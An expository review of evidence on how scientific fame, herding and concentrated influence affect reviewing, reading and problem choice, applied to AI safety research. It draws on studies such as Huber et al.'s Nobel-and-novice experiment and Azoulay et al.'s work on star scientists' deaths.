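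The effect of the appointment was larger when the quality of a paper was harder to judge. Among the newest papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was concentrated in papers that used new concepts or drew on distant fields. Younger and less eminent scientists gained more than well-known ones. Much alignment research is new and appears outside established journals, so a name may matter more there than it did for the average paper in this study. But everyone in the study had already won a prize, so it provides little evidence about the gap between a famous researcher and an unknown one.

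Citations are also an imperfect measure of what people work on. The extra citations came slightly more from papers on closely related subjects than from other papers, so a few may reflect new work on the winner's topic. Others may come from scientists who would have done the same project anyway and added a reference to a newly famous colleague.

### What reviewers accept

Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote a finance paper together. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, which carried Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author, since the name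 could not have affected their decision to take part.

| Author shown on the paper | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These differences grow when a journal uses several reviewers. If a paper stays in consideration only when neither of two independent reviewers recommends rejection, it would do so about 12 per cent of the time under Inoua's name, 27 per cent with no name and 60 per cent under Smith's.

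Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Editors ask for reviews to get opinions that do not depend on the author's reputation. Trusting a laureate on a point one cannot check may be reasonable, but a reviewer who does so gives the editor little information beyond the author's name.

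Smith's name also attracted more reviewers. Among the researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review when the invitation named him, compared with 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua and 30.7 per cent when it named nobody. Reviewers who knew that Inoua was the author when they agreed to review were less harsh than those who learned it only from the paper, which offset part of his disadvantage.

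Huber and colleagues tested one paper and an extreme difference in fame, so their figures are a poor guide to what happens when a well-known researcher competes with a slightly less well-known one. Other kinds of status seem to matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that appeared to come from more or less prestigious countries and universities, and found only slight differences (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*). But a university's name is much weaker evidence about a particular author than a Nobel Prize is, and the participants were rating abstracts rather than deciding whether to accept full papers.

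Computer scientists, at least, do seem to be influenced by famous names. According to *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, reviewers for one computing conference were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors when they could see who had written them. They also favoured papers from top universities and companies. Computing is closer to AI safety than finance is, since many alignment researchers send their work to computing conferences.

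Reviewers may also follow each other. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers write their own reviews before discussing each paper. The experimenters chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. If reviewers follow whoever speaks first, papers with a favourable opener should do better.

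The requests worked reasonably well. Openers had given the paper an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. Herding would have produced a difference in the opposite direction, and this one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from an 8 percentage point disadvantage for the first group to a 1 point advantage. After the discussion, reviewers moved their scores towards the average of the original scores, regardless of who had spoken first.

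This result is consistent with the cascade models, because the ICML reviewers had written down their own opinions before they saw anyone else's. A newcomer who asks a senior researcher what to work on before forming a view lacks that protection. The trial varied who spoke first, not who was famous, so it cannot show whether reviewers defer to an eminent colleague. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a 1991 experiment in which participants' status affected how the first proposal influenced a group's decision.

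### What researchers study

Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) studied something closer to problem choice in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*. They traced how five topics, including deep learning and quantum computing, spread through the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates. They searched the titles of 200,476 publications by 2,583 professors and found 241 cases in which a department took up one of the topics. In 88 of these (37 per cent), the department hired somebody who already worked on the topic. In the rest, an existing professor started publishing on it.

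To estimate how many of those hires brought a topic with them by coincidence, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the paper titles at random among the professors and counted again. For mechanism design, which studies how to write rules for self-interested participants, hiring accounted for 48 per cent of the real cases and 21 per cent of the shuffled ones. Three other topics also showed a significant difference, but deep learning did not, at 35 per cent against 34. It may have become so popular that professors everywhere took it up without a new colleague introducing it.

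In 81 per cent of the cases that involved hiring, the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Ordinary hiring would produce this pattern even without deference to elite departments. Eighteen of the departments trained half of all the professors, and only 12 per cent of professors work somewhere more prestigious than where they trained, so the topics they bring with them will mostly move down the ranking.

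Morgan and colleagues then simulated how ideas would spread through this hiring network. Ideas that started at prestigious universities reached more departments than equally good ideas from elsewhere, and the advantage was greatest for weak ideas. Very good ideas tended to spread widely wherever they began. In the first version, ideas spread only through hiring, but adding other routes did little to reduce the advantage. The simulation shows that prestige could have this effect, but does not measure how often real researchers choose a topic because of prestige.

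Researchers might also choose a topic simply because many others work on it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, looked for this in 315,082 physics papers from 1976 to 2009, which a standard classification divides into 5,472 topics. They estimated how the number of new papers on a topic depends on how many it already has:

new papers ∝ (existing papers)^α

If α is 0, the size of a topic makes no difference, and if α is 1, a topic with twice as many papers attracts twice as many new ones. The estimates for different years ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, so a topic ten times as large as another attracted about three to seven times as many new papers. Wei and colleagues conclude that physicists follow hot topics, though less strongly than people follow the crowd in most of the other networks they compared.

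But a topic can attract papers in proportion to its size without anyone chasing popularity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics* that α will be 1 if every published paper is equally likely to lead to another. The physics estimates are below 1, so large topics were growing more slowly for their size than small ones. Many of the new papers presumably came from people who were already working on the topic and had not made a fresh choice.

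Li and colleagues extended the analysis to mathematics, economics and biomedicine, using databases that ranged from about 240,000 economics papers to almost 22 million biomedical ones. Larger topics attracted more new papers in every field. Papers in top journals followed large topics less closely than other papers did. In physics, α was 0.59 for top journals and 0.73 for other papers, and in mathematics it was 0.68 and 0.92. Li and colleagues acknowledge that large topics may attract scientists because those topics are the most valuable, and that they have no good way to measure scientific value. Neither they nor Wei and colleagues recorded whether a famous researcher had championed a topic.

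The evidence that fame affects which problems researchers choose is much weaker than the evidence that it affects reading and reviewing. A newcomer risks much less by reading a famous researcher's paper than by spending two years on that researcher's problem, so fame may affect the choice of problem much less than it affects reading.

### Whose forecasts people in AI safety trust

In October 2022, Sam Clarke surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI safety. Clarke asked whose opinions they relied on for AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 people answered. Each could rank the three people they deferred to most.

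In Clarke's (2023) survey, *Deference on AI timelines*, the people respondents most often said they deferred to were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the question. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the broad pattern.

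Some of the people on this list rely on similar assumptions and arguments, so it is less varied than it looks. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report into an "Open Philanthropy cluster", put Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and gave Kokotajlo his own. Clarke also suspected that some of the less frequently named people deferred to members of these clusters. If so, more of the community's opinion came from a few sources than the answers suggest. Open Philanthropy also funded the field, so the effects of money and deference are hard to separate here too.

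Clarke was surprised by how many people named themselves, and suggested that people with independent views may have been keener to respond because "it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter thought this could affect even anonymous answers, since people may not want to admit to themselves that they lack a view of their own. The commenter suggested that the survey might really measure whom people claim to defer to. One respondent later suspected that they had been too eager to claim an inside view, when they had partly picked up their beliefs from the people around them. The survey had no standard for how much of an argument someone had to examine before a view counted as their own.

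The survey had 91 volunteers, too few and too self-selected to show how common deference was among forum users, let alone among professional alignment researchers. It does show that many of those who admitted to deferring named the same few people. It covered a belief rather than a choice of problem, though the belief can affect the choice. Someone who expects very powerful AI within five years has reason to avoid a ten-year project. But many other projects remain, and two people who both trust Cotra's forecast may pick entirely different ones.

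### When the readers are AI agents

AI systems now search the literature and develop hypotheses, so what they choose to read can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave 1,000 AI agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent could choose any number of articles to read in full. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and worked in ten communities of 100, choosing one after another. The agents in only five of the communities saw how many earlier members had picked each paper.

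| Average result | Choices hidden | Choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Papers picked per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers picked at least once in a community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's picks | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Across the five communities combined, agents picked 90 different papers when earlier choices were hidden and 73 when they were visible. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a few papers get nearly all of it, rose from 0.753 to 0.844. The most popular papers were mostly the same either way, so seeing earlier choices mainly concentrated attention on papers the model already favoured.

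A second experiment tested whether popularity could also make the agents pick papers they would otherwise have ignored. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and gave a random half of them five fictitious earlier picks each, varying which half across 20 new communities of ten agents. Agents picked a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had the fictitious picks and 14 per cent of the time when it did not, a difference of 45.55 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90).

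Five picks would be weak evidence of a paper's quality even if they were real, because the earlier agents were copies of the same model and had read the same abstracts.

The experiment tested the effect of popularity, not fame, because the agents never saw the authors' names. They also did not have to read what they picked or spend months working on it, and another model might behave differently. To test deference to a prominent researcher, an experimenter could hide the counts, put a famous name on randomly chosen abstracts and ask each agent to propose a research project instead of a reading list.

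## How concentrated influence is in safety research

If newcomers to AI safety follow the same few people, those people should stand out in records of who writes the field's papers, who works together and who gets cited. Several groups have compiled such records and found a few people in central positions. But studies of most other sciences find the same pattern, and it can arise even if nobody defers to anyone.

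### Three ways to measure concentration

The simplest measure is a top share, such as the percentage of all citations that go to the most-cited 1 per cent of researchers. It is easy to understand but ignores how citations are spread among everyone else. The Gini coefficient takes everyone into account. If x₁ to xₙ are the citation counts of n researchers, from lowest to highest, and μ is the average, then:

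G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n²μ)

*Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* uses this formula to compare how many biomedical papers different institutions publish and reports a value of 0.91, close to the maximum of 1.

Betweenness measures researchers' position in a network rather than their credit. The network links any two researchers who have written a paper together. A researcher's betweenness is the share of the shortest routes between other people in the network that pass through that researcher.

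Suppose a field has five researchers. Ana, Ben and Cal wrote one paper together, Cal and Dee wrote another, and Dee and Eve wrote a third. Some of them have also published alone.

| Researcher | Citations | Routes between other people that pass through this researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 of 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Dee | 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Cal | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Eve | 2 | 0 of 6 |

Ana is the top fifth of the field and has 80 per cent of the citations. The Gini coefficient is:

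(−4 × 2 − 2 × 4 + 0 × 6 + 2 × 8 + 4 × 80) / (5 × 100) = 0.64

Cal has the highest betweenness but hardly any citations, while Ana connects nobody. Studies of citations and of co-authorship can therefore identify different people as the centre of the same field. The Gini coefficient also depends on who is in the sample. Adding five uncited researchers raises it to 0.82 without changing Ana's citation count.

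### The people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to study the split between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They classed authors as pure safety or pure ethics if their papers matched terms from only one list, and as mixed otherwise.

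In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, compared with about half if authors had chosen partners at random. But the calculation seems to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, and the three percentages agree exactly if mixed authors are excluded. So specialists in each field mostly work with each other, but about half the people in the network are not specialists.

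According to the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's study, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics research. The detailed results are for authors rather than papers, and they show that the 5 per cent of authors with the most connections, about 230 people, lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. To test whether this was unusual, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, and the figure was still 86.4 per cent. When they instead rewired the links at random, keeping each author's number of links the same, it fell to 77.0 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some authors have far more co-authors than others, which is normal in co-authorship networks.

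A group of social science doctoral students studied AI safety using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that they chose by hand. They started with landmark papers and added others from social media, forums, four expert reading lists and searches for prominent researchers. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. To keep papers with long author lists from dominating the co-author network, the students gave each pair of co-authors on a paper with n authors a link of strength 1/√(n − 1).

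Over 95 per cent of these authors belonged to one connected network. The students report that fewer than 10 per cent had more than one affiliation across their papers, but that they made up over 60 per cent of the top quarter by betweenness. These two figures cannot both describe all 1,815 authors, since 10 per cent would be about 180 people and 60 per cent of the top quarter about 270. Perhaps the students ranked only authors with betweenness above zero. An author with only one paper always has a betweenness of zero, because their co-authors are all directly linked to each other. People who have moved between institutions have usually written several papers, so they would tend to rank highly even if moving had no effect of its own.

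Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers in this sample, but elite universities were more central in the network of institutions. The students took this to mean that the companies' researchers mostly work with their own colleagues. One commenter suggested that fellowship programmes might explain the universities' position, because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions and fellows may list their graduate schools as their affiliation. The commenter also thought the sample of 200 papers was too small, as MATS alone had contributed to about 185. They estimated that adding the papers listed by several such organisations would bring the total to 400 to 500.

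Another commenter objected that the students had sampled what a few communities treat as the canon. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, just one of the 200 papers in the sample. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis on a larger, less selective sample, and plan to. Until then, their network is better evidence of how well-known papers connect than of how far a few people dominate the field, because searching for papers by prominent researchers inflates those researchers' share of the sample.

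### Writing the most and mattering the most

Research on global catastrophic risk is a second young safety field. It covers dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI that could kill a large share of humanity. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open catalogue of research for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped these by how much their reference lists overlapped and removed the irrelevant groups, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

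The field grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in only two of the ten clusters, one on the field's foundations and the other on food security and resilience. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger wrote the most documents overall, and many of the other prolific authors worked at the same few institutes.

Going by citations and the catalogue's relevance scores, Jehn and colleagues name Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as the most influential authors. Their works introduced or popularised the field's main concepts. Ćirković is also among the most prolific authors, but the two lists are mostly different. Jehn and colleagues think that researchers in many disciplines probably cite the foundational works for their definitions. A climate scientist may therefore cite Bostrom's definition of existential risk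 without following him in choosing a research topic.

In one case, there is better evidence that earlier work affected the choice of problems. Jehn and colleagues report that the foundational works directly inspired the food security cluster, which began around 2015. They based this on the content of the research as well as the counts. Their method probably makes the field look more unified than it is, though, because they dropped documents that shared no references with the main group. They checked the dropped documents by hand for important omissions but added only a few to the discussion.

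### Newcomers and the old canon

AI safety is growing so fast that its older researchers may be losing influence. One team used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that three major machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It classed 2,328 as AI safety. The annual number rose from 9 to 999, and safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent, even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place in 2026.

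Most of the growth came from outside the established safety organisations. The team searched the papers for affiliations with these organisations and for acknowledgements of support from them or from safety funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 (16 per cent) of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the team estimates that it missed about 10 per cent of affiliations. Open Philanthropy was still by far the most credited philanthropic funder, named in 120 papers over the whole period, compared with 10 for the next most common.

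New authors have not spread evenly across topics. The team sorted the papers into 17 topics, and interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457) make up 48 per cent of them. The Gini coefficient across all 17 topics is 0.65. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, has 27 papers, and AI control has nine. These figures depend on how the team divided up the topics, and some kinds of safety research rarely appear at conferences. Still, the spread of topics is more relevant to premature convergence than the spread of authors, because many researchers with no ties to each other can all work on the same problem.

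Growth can also strengthen a field's existing canon. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. In years when a subject produced more papers, its most-cited papers received a larger share of the new citations. Electrical and electronic engineering is an example:

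| Papers published that year | Citations to the top 1% of papers | Citations to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | Slightly above 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | Slightly above 20% |

The list of leading papers also became more stable as fields grew. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking the next. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors have to present their work in relation to those papers. Even veteran scholars cited the canon more as their field grew, which suggests that newcomers' inexperience is not the main reason for the pattern.

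AI safety alone is about the size of the fields in which Chu and Evans found an unsettled canon. But its conference papers belong to machine learning, which is far larger, so it is unclear which of their figures apply. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans also cannot rule out that the passage of time explains why larger fields have more settled canons. A new field may try various approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. In that case, the stable canon would cause the growth, and agreement on it would be a sign of success.

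### Is this unusual for a science?

Citations are already very unequally distributed in ordinary science. In a typical academic institution, about 75 per cent of citations go to the top 25 per cent of papers, according to *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals*. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) compared Gini coefficients for citations over five years and found that preprints, on which AI safety relies heavily, are more unequal than journal articles. A safety field would therefore probably look somewhat more concentrated than a journal-based science even if its members deferred no more than other scientists.

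Citations have also become more concentrated among researchers. In *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), Nielsen and Andersen examined 118 disciplines in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. The most-cited 1 per cent of researchers had 14 per cent of all citations in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2015. Their share rose whether Nielsen and Andersen gave every author full credit for a paper or divided the credit by the number of authors. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of them suggests that bigger teams could be part of the cause, but says this needs more research. In computer science, the discipline closest to AI safety, concentration instead fell by 7 per cent. This is weak evidence, though, because the study covered only 15,087 computer science papers, compared with 9.6 million in clinical medicine.

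Among papers, unlike among researchers, citations seem to have become less concentrated. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2008) reports this decline on three measures, and one reason for it is that fewer papers go uncited. But Kim, Adolph and colleagues have since shown with simulations that the Gini coefficient and similar measures are biased downwards when the number of papers and citations grows, so some of the decline may not be real. The two trends are compatible because leading researchers can increase their share of citations by putting their names on more papers, even if citations are spread more evenly among papers.

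### An insular field

AI safety is more unusual in how much of its work happens within one community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, funders and publishing forums. (Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, is also Transformer's main funder.) Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities and are friends, partners or former colleagues. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

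Roytburg and Miller's data also suggest that safety research is a close-knit field. Among pairs of safety authors, 23.6 per cent were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors and 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field.

Insularity has practical advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. For people who expect dangerous systems within a few years, waiting for outside reviewers could mean finishing too late to be useful.

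Concentrated influence gives outsiders fewer chances to correct mistakes that insiders share. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Another team has warned that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community writes most of the papers on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The team compares this work to research on ape language about 50 years ago, when scientists saw what they hoped to see.

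### Concentration without deference

A few papers or researchers can end up with most of the citations because the work is better. This can also happen through cumulative advantage, in which being ahead brings further gains. For example, researchers often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so a paper with more citations is easier to find and cite again, whoever wrote it.

Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its current share. After many citations, the first paper's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. So there is an even chance that one paper has more than three-quarters of the citations, even though the papers are equally good and the authors' names had no effect.

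With thousands of such papers instead of two, the Gini coefficient would settle near 0.5, about what Chu and Evans found in the largest fields. But the top 1 per cent of papers would get only about 5.6 per cent of citations, compared with 16.7 per cent in electrical engineering at its largest. Quality, an early start or a famous author could each account for the difference. Experiments show that a famous name can affect what people read and accept, but they don't show how much of a field's citation inequality it causes.

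Co-authorship is an even more indirect sign of influence. A senior researcher may appear on thirty papers because students asked for help with their own ideas, or because the lab lists its head on every paper. Someone can also influence many people without writing papers with any of them. Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction helped bring many of today's prominent safety researchers into the field, but this would not appear in a network of conference papers.

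Most of these studies left out the writing in which safety researchers tend to argue about priorities. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) drew most of its 1,780 safety papers from the websites of 35 organisations and of individual researchers, because there was no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. It excluded blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata. But posts on forums such as LessWrong have authors, dates and links, so someone could index them alongside papers and count how often each author's posts led to further work.

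Better data would come from tracking newcomers instead of papers. For each person's first independent project, researchers would record the topic, the mentor, the funder and what the person had planned to study before meeting the mentor. They would have to include people who left the field without publishing, since citation data omit them. They could also sort citations by purpose, to separate papers that continue a prominent researcher's project from those that only borrow a definition.

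## What happened to scientific fields after a leading scientist died

Economists use the mid-career deaths of famous scientists to study how the rest of a field responds to losing one, since they can't remove a scientist themselves. They treat these deaths as a natural experiment, an event outside anyone's control that separates similar groups almost as a lottery would. A heart attack, for example, has nothing to do with how promising the scientist's subject is. Other kinds of departure are less useful, because a scientist may retire when her subject has run out of good problems, and others who then leave may have noticed the same thing.

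The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". According to Cape and Islands NPR (2019), Planck was frustrated that eminent colleagues, notably Einstein, resisted quantum mechanics.

### How economists compared the fields

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for a similar effect in everyday research. They started with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while they were still publishing or holding grants.

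Azoulay and colleagues defined each subfield as the set of papers most similar in content to one of a star's own papers. They used the papers from the last five years of the star's life on which the star was the last author, the place that life scientists give to the head of the laboratory. An algorithm in the medical database PubMed found the similar papers using titles, abstracts and keywords assigned by professional indexers. The definition didn't use citations or co-authorship because the star's death might affect both.

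The subfields are much narrower than what most people would call a field. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died of cancer in 2003, had 12, one for each paper on which he was last author between 1998 and 2002. One is based on a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, for which the algorithm found 72 related papers. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers.

The 452 stars who died had 3,076 subfields between them. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues matched these stars' papers with others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose last author was a star of similar age who had not died. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten such matches, including one on the hepatitis C virus. This produced 31,142 control subfields. In the year of the death, affected subfields had 76 papers on average and control subfields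 had 77, although the researchers did not match on this number.

The next step was a difference-in-differences comparison, which checks whether the affected subfields changed more than the controls did. Leaving out the adjustments for calendar year and the subfield's age, the estimated effect is:

effect = (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star lived) − 1

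A "rise" in these results means more papers than expected from the controls, not necessarily more than before the death. Suppose that output falls from ten papers a year to eight after a death, while output in the controls falls from ten to seven over the same period. The effect is 0.8 ÷ 0.7 − 1, a rise of 14 per cent, even though the affected subfield shrank. In the real data, activity also declined in both groups, after peaking about two years before the death or the matching date for the controls.

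### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from outsiders

Azoulay and colleagues excluded the star's own papers and grouped the rest by whether any author had ever published with the star. The confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| By collaborators | −20.7% | −29.1% to −11.3% |
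| By everyone else | +8.6% | +2.5% to +14.9% |
| Total | +5.2% | −0.6% to +11.4% |

The total can rise despite the large fall among collaborators because they wrote only about 11 per cent of the papers. Of every 100 papers, 11 would have come from collaborators and 89 from other people. After the death, the total becomes:

11 × 0.793 + 89 × 1.086 ≈ 105

The total may not have risen, since its confidence interval includes zero. The fall in collaborators' papers and the rise in non-collaborators' papers are much clearer. Both began after the death and grew over the following years. Non-collaborators' papers also increased after sudden deaths, when the star had no time to arrange a succession. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed the same pattern, falling by about 23 per cent among collaborators and rising by about 12 per cent among others.

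The additional papers were often important ones, at least judging by citations. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper against all the biomedical papers published in the same year:

| Citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

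The changes in the lowest three groups could easily be due to chance.

After a star died, non-collaborators mostly worked on the subfield's main topics but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of their papers close in content to the star's own work increased by about 12 per cent, while the number of more distant papers did not increase. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14 per cent, while those that cited some of its earlier work did not increase. The new papers also tended to cite more recent research. Azoulay and colleagues found no radical disruption, however, when they measured how far the new work displaced the work it built on.

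Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. Few were beginners or established rivals of the star. Their overall number of papers and NIH grants did not rise, so they must have given up work on other subjects to enter this one. This is better evidence about problem choice than the experiments with famous names, because it shows that established scientists changed what they worked on. It also suggests that they did not need extra money to do so.

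### Why outsiders had stayed away

In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant panels and only three edited journals, so few could have used these roles to block outsiders' grants or papers. Leaving those six out hardly changed the results. Stars could still have written hostile reviews or given discouraging advice, which these records do not cover.

Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure put outsiders off. To test this, they split the subfields at the median of various measures and estimated the increase in non-collaborators' papers separately for each half. The last four rows cover only the subfields of the more highly cited stars, where most of the increase happened.

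| Measure | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to each other | +22% | +7% |
| How tightly its authors collaborate | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

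Outsiders entered a field most after the death of a very eminent star, and less where the star left behind a close-knit group or collaborators with influence over journals and funding. Azoulay and colleagues treated writing editorials as a sign that someone was probably a journal editor. When the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels, outsider entry did not clearly increase.

These comparisons are only correlations. The timing of a star's death was roughly random, but the star's eminence and how close-knit the subfield was were not. Several of the differences, including those for similarity and collaboration, are small enough that they could be due to chance. The largest difference between eminent and less eminent stars is for NIH funding, but this may be because other applicants face less competition for grants when a very well-funded laboratory closes.

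Even if stars did deter outsiders, the reason is unclear. Outsiders may have expected reviewers to side with the star, or expected the star to reach the answer first. They may also have trusted the star's view of the subject and thought they had nothing to add. Only this last reason is epistemic deference. All three would keep outsiders away from a topic until the star died, so researchers cannot tell from the deaths which one applied.

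In an early version of the study, from 2015, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to keep their positions "a bit too long". In the published version, they wrote instead that the effect on society's welfare is ambiguous. The outsiders wrote their new papers instead of doing other work elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable that work would have been. The stars had also probably contributed a great deal before their last few years.

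### What co-authors and students lost

Collaborators lost interest in the star's subfield, and they also published less overall. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, examined the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists and found that the stars' co-authors published about 5 to 8 per cent less, after adjusting for the quality of the journals. A working paper on the same research, with the same title, reports that most of the 5,267 co-authors were not working on a project with the star at the time, and that their last joint paper was on average about nine years old. The decline became clear only three or four years after the death, and there was no sign of recovery.

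Losing access to grants does not seem to explain the fall in co-authors' output. Co-authors of stars with connections to NIH panels lost no more than others, and neither did the stars' former students. Shared subject matter was more important. The estimates imply a fall of about 17 per cent for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for the rest. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang conclude that co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out every kind of favouritism, such as a star speaking to a journal editor on a co-author's behalf. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, also used unexpected deaths of life scientists and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who were intellectually close to the deceased.

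The two studies of scientists' deaths are compatible, because a leading scientist's close colleagues can lose a good source of ideas while more distant researchers gain an opportunity. Both effects are therefore likely when a leader leaves a field that depends heavily on a few people.

Evidence from outside biomedicine comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost many people and others hardly any, for reasons unrelated to the promise of their research, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare them.

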